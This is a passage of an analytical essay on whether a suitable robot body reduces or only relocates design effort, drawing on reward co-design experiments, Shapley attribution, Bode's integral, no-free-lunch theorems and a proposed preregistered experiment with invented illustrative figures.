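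STARC comes closer to measuring the harm from a wrong setting, because it gives an upper bound on how much true reward a faulty reward function can lose. The information bound by Marklund and colleagues also concerns bad outcomes, but only those below a safety threshold. Neither covers faults in the body, such as a badly made foot. For bodies, the analyst could move each setting a fixed distance outside its working range, let the robot walk, and record the damage and repair time alongside the bit count.

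## Adding the parts into one total, and why no measure is accepted

Four of the measures give a total for a whole design. For Designs A and B, the totals are:

| Measure (all figures invented) | Design A | Design B | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of settings | 40 | 37 | B |
| Stored bits, at 8 per setting | 320 | 296 | B |
| Working hours | 500 | 420 | B |
| Required precision, in bits | 66 | 91 | A |

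Design B has the lower total on three of the four measures, but these aren't three independent results, because the number of stored bits is always 8 times the number of settings. Only the hours measure design effort, and the other three measures describe the finished specification. The comparison leaves out control effort and the information bounds for priors and rewards because each covers only some of the parts.

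### Choosing the weights

An analyst can get a single number by giving each measure a weight and adding the results. If an hour counts as 1 and a bit of required precision counts as *w*, Design A scores 500 + 66*w* and Design B scores 420 + 91*w*. The scores are equal when *w* is 3.2. Design B has the lower total if a bit is worth 3 hours, and Design A has the lower total if it is worth 4, but neither robot provides a basis for choosing the value. The sum also counts some work twice, because the designer of Design B spent part of the 420 hours finding the right stiffness for the springs, and the precision of that stiffness is also included in the 91 bits.

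Converting everything to percentages doesn't avoid the problem. If Design A's figures are the 100% baseline, Design B's are 92.5%, 92.5%, 84% and about 138%, which average 101.7%. If Design B's figures are the baseline instead, Design A's average 101.9%. Each design appears to take slightly more effort when the other is the baseline.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the four ratios and takes the fourth root, gives the same ranking whichever robot sets the scale. It puts Design B ahead by 0.2%. But if the analyst drops the stored bits because they repeat the settings, Design A is ahead by 2.3%.

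Weights are easier to justify for a particular user. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) points out that anyone with complete and consistent preferences can rank systems by a single utility. In the simplest case, this is the benefit from the system's performance minus the cost of each resource it uses. A company that cares only about wages can give all the weight to working hours, which makes Design B cheaper. Another company, which has to rebuild the robot in a workshop with poor tools, might care most about required precision and prefer Design A. Both companies can be right about their own needs, but neither preference settles whether a good body reduces design effort in general.

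### Dividing a saving between the parts

Even with an agreed measure, it can be unclear which part of a design to credit for a saving. Suppose an analyst records the total hours for four versions of a walking robot that all reach the same pass mark. The totals include the work of designing the legs and the hints for good movement in the shaped reward.

| Total hours (all figures invented) | Plain reward | Shaped reward |
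|---|---|---|
| Stiff legs | 1,000 | 700 |
| Springy legs | 600 | 500 |

The two changes together save 500 hours. Changing the legs first saves 400 hours, and then changing the reward saves another 100. Changing the reward first saves 300 hours, and then changing the legs saves another 200. Adding what each change saves on its own gives 700 hours, which is 200 too many. The savings could overlap like this if springy legs and a penalty for dragging toes both stop the robot from tripping, since the designer needs to solve that problem only once.

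Description length has a similar ambiguity. By the chain rule, the order in which the analyst describes the parts changes each part's share but not the total.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation, averages over all possible orders. Here the legs get (400 + 200)/2 = 300 hours and the reward gets (300 + 100)/2 = 200. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

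- The shares add up to the whole saving.
- Two parts that always contribute equally get equal shares.
- A part that never changes the total gets nothing.
- If the saving is the sum of two separate accounts, such as hours in the workshop and hours at the computer, each part's share is the sum of its shares in the two accounts.

Two analysts who accept these conditions and agree on the hours and the list of parts will therefore get the same answer. But the conditions are assumptions about what is fair, and a designer may have good reasons not to treat every order equally. For example, a designer who has to build a robot before tuning its reward could reasonably credit the legs with 400 hours and the reward with 100.

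The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the parts. Suppose the springs and curved feet save nothing unless the robot has both. If the analyst lists them as two parts instead of one, each gets about 133 hours and the reward gets 233. The legs' combined share falls from 300 hours to 267, although the robot and the hours are the same.

The Shapley value also takes a lot of data. With four parts, the analyst needs the hours for all 16 combinations of old and new parts, which would take about 8,000 hours of work at 500 hours each. The analyst needs this data only to work out how much of the saving came from the body. The hours for the first and last versions are enough to show that the total fell by half.

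### Searching for a body and a reward together

Experiments with simulated robots show that the value of a reward can depend strongly on the body. In *RoboMoRe*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier automatic design methods may arrive at the wrong body because they search for the best one under a single fixed reward, which favours one way of moving.

The first test compared two versions of the simulated four-legged Ant, one with short legs and a bulky body and the other with long, slender legs. With a reward that encouraged rolling, the short-legged ant covered a distance of 108.8 and the long-legged one only 5.1, because it kept overturning. With a reward that encouraged jumping, the long-legged ant covered 59.9 and the short-legged one 37.4. A designer's choice of body would therefore depend on which reward they had fixed.

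RoboMoRe uses a large language model to search for a body and a reward together. The model receives a description of the task, the simulator's code without its reward function, and a file describing the robot with the dimensions left blank. It proposes 25 bodies and 5 rewards, and is told to make each one quite different from those before it. A learning algorithm then trains an agent on each of the 125 pairs for 500,000 steps. In a second stage, the model revises the body and the reward in turn for the best 5% of pairs. The program keeps a revision only if it improves the score, and stops when neither kind helps.

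Fang and colleagues call their score efficiency, and define it as the distance the robot covers (or the height it jumps) divided by its volume. RoboMoRe got the highest efficiency on all eight tasks, but often by making the robot much smaller. On Half-Cheetah, its design was about 41 times as efficient as the standard human design but covered only 135.7 units, compared with 253.7 for the human design. On Walker, a two-legged robot, its design also covered slightly less distance than the human one.

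Fang and colleagues also ran the search with the body fixed, with the reward fixed, and with both fixed, to separate the contributions of body and reward. The table gives the efficiency for five of the tasks.

| Task | Neither redesigned | Reward only | Body only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 21.6 | 97.7 | 6,190 | 10,464 |
| Ant on desert terrain | 20.7 | 15.8 | 3,743 | 8,002 |
| Half-Cheetah | 4,985 | 7,946 | 67,992 | 129,441 |
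| Swimmer | 6.8 | 15.6 | 22,010 | 21,931 |
| Ant, jumping upwards | 6.1 | 279.4 | 6.3 | 396.5 |

For Ant, a new reward added 76 points with the standard body and 4,274 with the redesigned one. The relative gain, however, was smaller with the redesigned body, where the new reward multiplied the score by 1.7, compared with 4.5 for the standard body. Whether two parts reinforce each other or overlap can therefore depend on whether the analyst subtracts or divides the scores.

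The desert results don't depend on this choice. In the desert, the new reward lowered the score with the standard body and more than doubled it with the redesigned one. For Swimmer, the simplest robot, a new reward made almost no difference once the body had changed.

The jumping results need some caution. A fixed body has a fixed volume, so a rise in efficiency from 6.1 to 279.4 would mean that a new reward made the standard ant jump about 46 times as high, to a height of roughly 50. RoboMoRe's best design for this task reached 1.48. The "reward only" and "body only" figures for this task may have been swapped. If so, most of the gain in jumping would come from the body, as in the other tasks.

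Fang and colleagues also noticed that bodies that did well with the standard reward usually did well with other rewards, and that poor bodies rarely improved. A designer might therefore discard the worst bodies early without testing every reward on them. The experiments measure the performance of the finished robots, not the work of designing them, so they don't show whether design hours interact in the same way. They do show that nobody can assume a reward has a fixed value to add to the value of a body.

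### Inferring the parts from behaviour

Without the four versions to compare, an analyst could try to infer each part's contribution from the finished robot's behaviour, but behaviour alone can't determine even a simpler division into two parts. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved this for inverse reinforcement learning, the method of inferring a reward from behaviour. The two parts are the reward, which represents what the agent wants, and the planner, which is everything that turns a reward into behaviour, including mistakes.

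Suppose a robot crosses a room slowly and stops before every rug. It may have a reward for speed and a learning program that copes badly with rugs, or a reward for caution and an excellent program. It may even have a reward for rushing onto rugs and falling over, and a program that always does the opposite of what earns reward. All three combinations produce the same behaviour, so watching the robot for longer doesn't show which one it has.

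The theorem is that for every policy and every reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into that policy. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy.

The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest, which is the principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. A planner and a reward together determine the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Three contrived pairs come close to this minimum:

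1. A planner that always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything.
2. A planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else.
3. A planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with the second pair's reward multiplied by −1.

None of these sensibly describes what the agent wants, but a preference for simplicity would favour them. The true explanation also has a counterpart of nearly the same length, in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses it back. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what an agent wants from the opposite.

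These results assume a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, need only a short program. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the contrived ones. Their evidence is the amount of detail needed to describe human biases. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conclude that inferring what people want requires assumptions about what counts as rational behaviour, which observation alone can't supply.

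The theorem matters less for Designs A and B because their designers wrote down the parts. An analyst with access to the reward file can read the reward instead of inferring it. The theorem matters more for an animal, whose "reward" nobody wrote down, or for a competitor's robot with secret code.

Even with all the files available, the contrived pairs suggest that a designer could shorten the reward by moving its content into another part. The designer of Design A could program a complete gait as a prior and set the reward to zero, or write a reward for each movement of that gait and add a simple program that always takes the action with the highest reward. The robot would walk the same way in both cases, but the description of the gait would be in the prior in the first case and in the reward in the second. A shorter reward is therefore weak evidence of less total design effort unless the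 analyst also checks whether the other parts have grown.

### The complexity of languages

Linguists have argued for decades over a claim much like the conservation claim. In 1958 Charles Hockett wrote that all languages seem to have about the same total grammatical complexity, counting both syntax (the arrangement of words in sentences) and morphology (in linguistics, the structure of words). He expected a language with simple words to need more complicated sentences, much as a robot with a simple body might need a more complicated reward.

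Miestamo (2017), in *Linguistic Diversity and Complexity*, critically evaluates this claim against attempts to measure the complexity of whole languages. Miestamo had earlier argued that such measurements are difficult because they have to cover every part of a language and the parts have to be comparable. The same two problems arise for robots, because a count of settings is incomplete and the parts of a design have no common unit.

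Koplenig, Wolfer and Meyer (2023), in *A large quantitative analysis of written language*, tried to avoid adding the parts by measuring how hard it is to predict the next word or character of a text from what came before. Knowing the grammar, vocabulary and spelling can help with this, so one number reflects many parts of the language. A compression program made the predictions. It improves as it reads more, so the researchers extrapolated from texts of increasing length to estimate how well it would eventually do.

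They applied this to 41 collections of texts in a total of 2,069 languages. If all languages were equally complex, a language's rank in one collection should not help predict its rank in another. But the average correlation between rankings was 0.67 for words and 0.55 for characters, on a scale from −1 to 1. Languages with more speakers also tended to be harder to predict. Koplenig and colleagues took both results as evidence against equal complexity.

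The choice of unit still affected the ranking. In a collection of United Nations documents, Chinese took 3.03 bits per character, at least twice as much as any of the other five official languages, but measured by words it was in the middle of the range. The word rankings also correlated only weakly with recorded Bible readings in 29 languages, averaging 0.18, though Koplenig and colleagues call this test preliminary. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on accepting predictability as a stand-in for overall complexity.

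There seems to be no published direct reply to their study. A follow-up, *Languages with more speakers tend to be harder to (machine-)learn*, used language models to test the related assumption that all languages are equally hard to learn. In *Human Languages Trade Off Complexity Against Efficiency* (2023), the same three linguists argued that greater complexity brings greater efficiency. If so, how a language compares with others may depend on which of the two is measured.

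A year before the main study, Bentz, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion by a different method in *Complexity trade-offs and equi-complexity in natural languages* (2022). They described each language by a list of measurements, put them on a common scale and weighted them equally. Chinese had more complex syntax than Turkish but simpler morphology. When they combined the two kinds of measurement for 44 languages, only 5 of the 946 pairs differed significantly. They considered the claim of equal complexity "largely confirmed".

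That conclusion is stronger than the test can support, because failing to detect a difference does not show that two languages are equal. In an example they invented to explain the method, language B scores higher than language A on all six measures, but the test gives a probability of 0.24 that a difference this large would arise by chance, so they call the languages roughly equal. The test pools each language's scores and ignores which measure they came from. A test that compares the languages one measure at a time would give a probability of about 0.03, if the measures were independent.

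Bentz and colleagues point out that using more measures covers more of a language but makes its overall position less certain, because different measures often give very different values. They also prove that a trade-off between two parts doesn't imply equal totals. For example, suppose three robots take 10, 20 and 30 bits to specify the body and 50, 30 and 10 to specify the reward. The reward takes fewer bits whenever the body takes more, but the totals are 60, 50 and 40, so a perfect trade-off between body and reward is compatible with the reduction claim.

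Bentz and colleagues also report an objection that the claim of equal complexity may be impossible to refute, since its defenders can always suggest that the missing complexity lies in some unmeasured part of language. They answer that Hockett's original claim covered only morphology and syntax. A defender of the conservation claim could likewise suggest that the missing design effort lies in some unmeasured part of the design. The conservation claim would be testable in the same way as Hockett's if it named its parts and its measure in advance.

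These disagreements arise because there is no known correct answer to check a measure against. For an earlier exercise, seven research teams proposed 34 measures of complexity for 37 languages. Berdicevskis and Çöltekin (2018) note in *Using Universal Dependencies in cross-linguistic complexity research* that a correct answer will never be available, because nobody can know the real values of what linguists call complexity. The specification complexity of a robot has the same problem, although the hours worked on it have a real value that somebody could record.

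### Comparing designs without a total

An analyst can avoid choosing weights by reporting every measure and saying that one design took less effort only if it is no worse on any measure and better on at least one. Such a design dominates the other. If Design B dominated Design A, it would have the lower score under every set of positive weights, so analysts who chose different weights would still agree on the ranking. With the figures at the start of this comparison, neither design dominates, because Design B is better on settings, stored bits and hours but worse on required precision.

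Comparing designs by dominance still requires choosing which measures to include, but that choice does less harm than it does in a weighted sum. Adding a measure can leave a comparison undecided, but it can never reverse which design dominates.

The disadvantage is that many comparisons end without a winner. If four measures each ranked two designs at random, one design would dominate the other in only one case in eight. With eight measures, it would do so in only one case in 128.

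A tiny difference can also prevent one design from dominating another. If Design B's required precision fell to 67 bits, it would still be one bit higher than Design A's, so Design B would not dominate. The analyst could treat differences below a threshold, such as 5%, as ties, preferably setting the threshold according to how accurate the measurements are. But with a 5% threshold, a design that needs 69 bits would tie with both a design that needs 66 and one that needs 72, although those two would not tie with each other. The analyst should therefore publish the original figures as well as the verdict.

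Martínez-Plumed and colleagues propose this kind of comparison for AI systems in general. They list eight resources that developers should report alongside performance: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human help, computation, network use and time. Systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto front. A new system counts as progress if it extends this front in a direction that some user cares about, even if it performs no better than existing systems.

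Martínez-Plumed and colleagues applied the method to DeepMind's Go programs. They compared playing strength, computation and human help, which they measured by the strength of the players each program learned from. AlphaGo Zero dominated the earliest version, AlphaGo Fan, because it played better, used less computation and needed no human games. Its successor AlphaZero was not on the front, but they still considered it a breakthrough because it could also play chess and shogi, which their three measures didn't capture. Comparing robots only on walking could similarly undervalue a body that also climbs ramps.

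In *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), Miles Brundage, one of the paper's co-authors, had already argued for counting human input. He suggested considering its quality as well as its quantity, with a unit such as the quality-adjusted research year. By that standard, 420 hours from an expert in springs would count for more than the same time from a beginner. Somebody would have to decide how much more, so this single measure would still have the problem of choosing weights.

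The main practical difficulty is that developers rarely publish the figures. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues examined 20 systems that had learned to play Atari video games. All 20 had needed hardware and software, but no description covered the hardware and only two fully covered the software. If the records of two robots had similar gaps, an analyst could not tell whether either one dominates the other.

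## Testing whether a body reduces the work or only moves it

If a suitable body always left the total design effort unchanged, design effort would be conserved. Control engineers have a conservation law of this kind, Bode's sensitivity integral, with a defined quantity, stated conditions and a proof. The claim that design effort is conserved would need all three and has none of them yet.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

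A feedback controller measures an error and acts to reduce it, as when a robot leans back after a push has tipped it forwards. If the pushes come and go too quickly, each correction arrives late and can make the error worse. The sensitivity S at a frequency ω is the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without feedback. Where |S| is 0.5, feedback halves the error, and where |S| is 2, it doubles it. Hendrik Bode showed that, under certain conditions,

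∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

Suppose a controller cuts errors to 37% of their size (a natural logarithm of −1) at every frequency up to 10 radians per second. That contributes −10 to the integral, so the controller must contribute +10 by amplifying errors at other frequencies. It could multiply them by 2.7 over another band 10 radians per second wide, or by only 1.1 over a band 100 wide. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down one part of a waterbed raises another.

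*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives the conditions and a short proof. The system must be linear, and stable both with and without feedback. Its response around the feedback loop is a ratio of two polynomials, N/D, and the degree of D must exceed that of N by at least two.

The sensitivity is then D/(D + N). The roots of D describe how the system moves without feedback, and the roots of D + N describe how it moves with feedback. Emami-Naeini and de Roover prove that the integral equals π/2 times the difference between the sums of these two sets of roots. The coefficients of the two highest powers in a polynomial determine the sum of its roots, and adding N to D changes neither coefficient if the degree of N is at least two lower than that of D. The two sums are then equal, so the integral is zero.

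The integral changes if a condition fails. In one of their examples, the degrees differ by only one and the integral is −π/2, so feedback reduces errors more than it amplifies them. If the system is unstable without feedback but meets the other conditions, the integral is positive and amplification outweighs reduction.

A different body can also change the total. Hancock and Ang (2018), in *Frequency Domain Properties and Fundamental Limits of Buffer-Feedback Regulation in Biochemical Systems*, studied how cells keep the concentration of a molecule steady. Besides feedback, many cells have a buffer, a reservoir that passively absorbs the molecule when there is too much and releases it when there is too little. Hancock and Ang proved that a buffer lowers Bode's integral by π/2 times a constant that measures how strongly it absorbs the molecule. Like a spring in a robot's leg, a buffer steadies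 the system without a controller.

Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, call Bode's integral a conserved quantity, but their own example depends on the body. A person balances a stick upright on one hand and reacts to what they see after a delay of τ seconds. If the person looks high enough up the stick, the greatest amplification of errors in what they see is at least e^(τp), where

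p = √((M + m)g / (Ml))

Here M is the mass of the arm, m the mass of the stick, g the acceleration due to gravity and l the stick's effective length, which is two thirds of its actual length. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a 3.25-kilogram arm and a 0.1-kilogram stick, the minimum is 2.6 for an effective length of 1 metre and 6.7 for 25 centimetres. Looking only half a metre up the longer stick raises its minimum from 2.6 to about 16. The brain can't get below these limits however well it controls the hand, but a longer stick or a better place to look lowers them.

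Bode's law therefore limits what different controllers can do with one body. It doesn't imply that two bodies have the same total, and that total is a property of the moving machine, not a measure of the work of designing it.

### No free lunch on average

In the 1990s, David Wolpert and others developed the no-free-lunch theorems, which prove that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Cullen Schaffer called his 1994 version a "conservation law for generalization performance".

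Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with a program that guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Any program makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. A program that expects the oatmeal to stay the same is therefore right as often, on average, as one that expects it to change.

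By analogy, a body or prior that helps with some tasks would do equal harm on others when performance is averaged over every possible history with equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the past then gives no information about the future. They accept only the weaker conclusion that no algorithm working from data alone succeeds in every situation where some other algorithm would.

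In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) agrees that the theorems don't imply that all problems should be treated as equally likely. He stresses that an algorithm does well only if it is aligned with the problems it is given. For example, he presumes that thousands of person-years of research have aligned algorithms with the useful cases of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities). This supports the sceptic's suspicion that somebody has to work to get a good fit, but the theorems don't determine how much work is needed.

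In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition under which all optimisation algorithms perform equally on a set of problems. Shuffling the scores of the possible solutions must always produce another problem in the set, and all the problems must be equally likely. Choosing a spring for a robot doesn't meet this condition. If the robot walks well with a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre, it will probably walk almost as well with 3,001, whereas in most shuffled versions the two scores would be unrelated. Igel and Toussaint consider the condition unlikely to hold for problems that matter in practice.

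Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems also have structure in common. They rearranged tables of data, including records of airline delays, into images and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The networks learned to predict the correct labels even though the data had no spatial structure. A prior developed for one task can therefore save work on quite different ones, and the same could be true of a body.

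### Where a policy's information comes from

The best argument for conservation is that the information in a finished policy must come from somewhere. The policy depends on the robot's design, the world in which it practises and its experience, which here means the chance events of training, such as random trial movements. Given complete descriptions of all three, and assuming that a computer can simulate the physics, a program could rerun the training and print the policy. Therefore

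K(policy) ≤ K(design, world, experience) + c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is the length of the instructions for rerunning the training. Describing the three together takes no more bits than describing them separately, apart from another constant, so the policy's complexity is also at most the sum of the three separate complexities plus a constant.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves a related theorem, that processing a description with a program can increase the information it contains about something else by at most the length of the program, up to a constant. A long training run can therefore create only a small amount of information about the task that wasn't already in the design, world or experience. If Design B walks with a shorter reward than Design A, a defender of the conservation claim could argue that the missing information must be in the springs.

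But the inequality gives only a minimum for the sum. Suppose a policy has a complexity of 1,000 bits, of which the world and experience can supply at most 600 (all figures invented). If we ignore the constant, the design must supply at least 400 bits. Designs of 420 and 900 bits both meet this requirement, so replacing the longer one with the shorter one would reduce the total. The longer design may simply include unnecessary detail, such as a random pattern painted on the robot's trunk.

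The designer also doesn't have to specify what the world and experience supply. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a noisy world whose rules are short, while the complexity of everything an agent observes grows in proportion to the time it spends there. A robot that practises for longer can therefore take in more information without the designer writing more code. With a springy leg, gravity and elasticity do part of what a controller would otherwise have to do. The policy may then be simpler, which would lower the minimum itself.

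Computing time can also replace things a designer would otherwise have to state. AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level without any human games. It started from the rules and a learning algorithm, both of which have short descriptions. By Kolmogorov's measure, its large network contains little more information than the rules, the algorithm and the random numbers used in training. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* argues that this measure misses most of what AlphaZero learned, because nobody with limited computing power could get the strategy from the rules without doing the calculations.

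The paper proposes a different quantity, epiplexity, which measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Epiplexity isn't conserved, because computation can increase it. However, it measures all structure, whether or not that structure helps with a particular task, so it wouldn't show how much of a robot's learning went into walking.

### How each side can win by definition

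A supporter of either claim can get the desired result by choosing the baseline. If the baseline includes physics and a complete pair of springy legs from a catalogue, one part number replaces Design B's 24 body settings. Design B's total then falls from 37 settings to 14, which looks like a large reduction compared with Design A's 40.

A supporter of conservation can instead include the whole history behind each body, from metallurgy to the study of animal legs. Adding the same hours to both designs shrinks the relative difference, as the simulator's 1,000 hours did. Ten million hours each (an invented figure) would reduce it to less than a thousandth of 1%, so almost any two robots would appear to take the same work. If the totals still differed noticeably, the supporter could look further back for hours to add to the smaller one.

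Both accounts can be accurate about the effort they include. But if the analyst can choose between them after seeing the results, no result could be evidence against the claim the analyst favours.

### A fair experiment

A fair test could proceed as follows:

1. The organisers fix the task, the floor conditions and the pass mark, and appoint judges who don't see the teams' rewards.
2. They publish the baseline, which includes a simulator, a parts catalogue, a code library and a language model that every team may use. If a team orders a custom part, the supplier's hours count.
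3. They register the measures and the analysis in advance. Total working hours are the main measure, and the organisers report the number of settings, description length and required precision separately.
4. They assign independent teams at random to stiff or springy legs, and to a plain reward (speed and falling only) or a shaped reward with extra terms for good movement. The teams design everything else themselves and log their hours under body, sensors, priors and reward.
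5. When a robot passes, its team receives a second task, such as climbing a ramp, and continues the log until the robot passes again.

Testing each body with each reward shows whether a reduction in design effort comes from the legs, the plain reward or the combination. Comparing only Designs A and B can't separate these. The combination can matter a great deal, as it did for the simulated ants that Fang and colleagues tested.

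The teams must not share notes, because one team could then save hours by learning from another's failed attempts. They also must not know about the ramp in advance, or they could prepare for it during the first task.

The stiff body also has to be a strong baseline. *Co-Design Is Powerful and Not Free* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target among obstacles. A search program adjusted either the controller alone or both the controller and the lengths of the arm's two links. In one example, adjusting both reduced the error score to about 0.02 within 20 to 30 rounds, while adjusting the controller alone took about 100 rounds to reach 0.03. Over many targets, changing the body helped most near obstacles and at the edge of the arm's reach. In open space, the original arm usually did just as well.

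An organiser could therefore make springy legs look good by comparing them with badly proportioned stiff ones. To avoid this, supporters of the conservation claim could choose the general layout of the stiff legs, while supporters of the reduction claim could choose that of the springy legs.

### What each claim predicts

The main result is the ratio of typical design hours for springy robots to those for stiff ones, counting work on the body, sensors, priors and reward. If a springy body reduces the total work, the ratio should be below 1. If the saving comes from the body itself, it should appear with both kinds of reward. If it appears only with the plain reward, the result supports only the narrower claim that a springy body saves work when combined with that reward.

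Under the conservation claim, the ratio should be close to 1, with more hours spent on the springy body and correspondingly fewer on the other parts. This shift in hours is necessary evidence because the totals could also be equal if the choice of legs made no difference to any part of the work. A ratio clearly above 1 would count against both claims.

The second task shows whether the saving lasts. If the springy robots took 80 fewer hours to design for the level floor but 100 more to adapt to the ramp, they would have taken 20 more hours in total. If they also took fewer hours to adapt to the ramp, the evidence that springy bodies reduce design work would be stronger.

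Failing to find a difference wouldn't show that the totals are equal, so the conservation claim needs an equivalence test, in which the organisers state beforehand how large a difference they will still treat as equality. With a margin of 25%, they might accept any ratio of the totals between 0.8 (1 divided by 1.25) and 1.25. They then run two tests, one to rule out a ratio of 0.8 or less and the other to rule out 1.25 or more. They can conclude that the totals are equal within the margin only if both tests succeed.

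The invented pair has a ratio of 0.84. A large enough experiment could show that this ratio is both below 1 and within the margin. The two sides would have to agree beforehand whether a 16% saving matters.

### How many teams it would take

Working times vary by multiples, so it is easier to analyse their logarithms. Suppose the logarithm of a team's hours has a standard deviation of 0.7, which means that a team one standard deviation slower than average takes about twice as long. This is an assumption, since nobody seems to have published suitable records for whole robots. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one body takes 1.25 times as many hours as the other, at the 5% significance level, the number of teams per body is

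2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.7² / (ln 1.25)² ≈ 155

That makes 310 teams, or about 78 for each combination of body and reward. If the springy body instead cut the hours by 25%, about 93 teams per body would be enough.

With a 25% margin, the equivalence test requires about 169 teams per body, even if the true totals are exactly equal. At 500 hours per robot for one body and 420 for the other, those 338 teams would work for about 155,000 hours, or 86 years of full-time work by one person, before starting on the ramp. A 10% margin would require about 924 teams per body. Testing whether the saving differs by a factor of 1.25 between the two kinds of reward would require about four times as many teams as detecting the saving itself.

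If every team designed both robots, the organisers could compare each team's speed on one with its speed on the other. The benefit depends on how well one speed predicts the other. In the Pursuit game that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, the correlation between students' results with two methods was 0.22. If the correlation between team speeds were the same, about 121 teams could replace 310. But each team's first design would influence its second, even if half the teams started with each body.

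### How existing evidence compares

The closest existing work on lasting benefits is *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021), which used simulated evolution to search for bodies made of jointed limbs. The search started with 576 bodies and trained each one by reinforcement learning. It then repeatedly picked four at random and trained an altered copy of the best. Each run trained about 4,000 bodies for 5 million steps each.

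Gupta and colleagues evolved some bodies on flat ground and others on rough ground where they also had to push a box. They then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained controllers from scratch on eight other tasks, such as climbing a slope and moving a ball. The bodies from the harder environment did better on seven of the eight. With only 1 million steps of practice, their advantage was clearer and covered all eight tasks. Since every controller started from scratch, this is good evidence that a body can make later learning easier.

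However, each run of the search used about 20 billion steps of practice. Even if the resulting body saved 4 million steps on every later task (an invented figure), it would take 5,000 tasks to save as many steps as the run used. This was computer time, and each run took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors, so it may have required little human work. But people also had to write the search program, create the rough ground and decide which bodies the program could consider. For example, they allowed only bodies with matching left and right sides, which makes balance easier to learn.

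The design system allows about 10¹⁸ bodies with fewer than ten limbs, so specifying one takes only about 60 bits. That figure excludes the work of designing the system, which is much of what the designers contributed.

The table compares this and other studies with the proposed experiment.

| Study | Different bodies? | Different rewards? | Human hours recorded? | New task afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
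| Haeufle and colleagues, on muscles and motors | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, on ways to help a learner | No | Yes, and different priors | Only for three experts | No |
| Ratner and colleagues, on separate rewards for each environment | No | Yes | Yes, for the reward | New environments only |
| Kim and colleagues, on constraints for legged robots | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues, on searching for body and reward together | Yes | Yes | No | No |
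| Zhang and colleagues, on adjusting an arm and its controller | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gupta and colleagues, on evolved bodies | Yes | No | No | Yes, eight |

None of these studies measured the work on all four parts of a design, although another study may have. The studies that recorded people's time kept the body fixed, and those that varied the body measured signals, training or performance instead.

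A smaller experiment could begin to fill this gap. Students could design both body and reward in a simulator, spending a few hours on each robot instead of several hundred. At 4 hours each, the 338 teams in the equivalence test would need about 1,350 hours. The experiment would give a first estimate of how much working times vary and whether designers who spend less time on the reward spend more on the body. But it would favour the springy legs, because changing a simulated spring takes a few keystrokes, while the designer of a real robot may have to order a new spring, fit it and repair whatever breaks.
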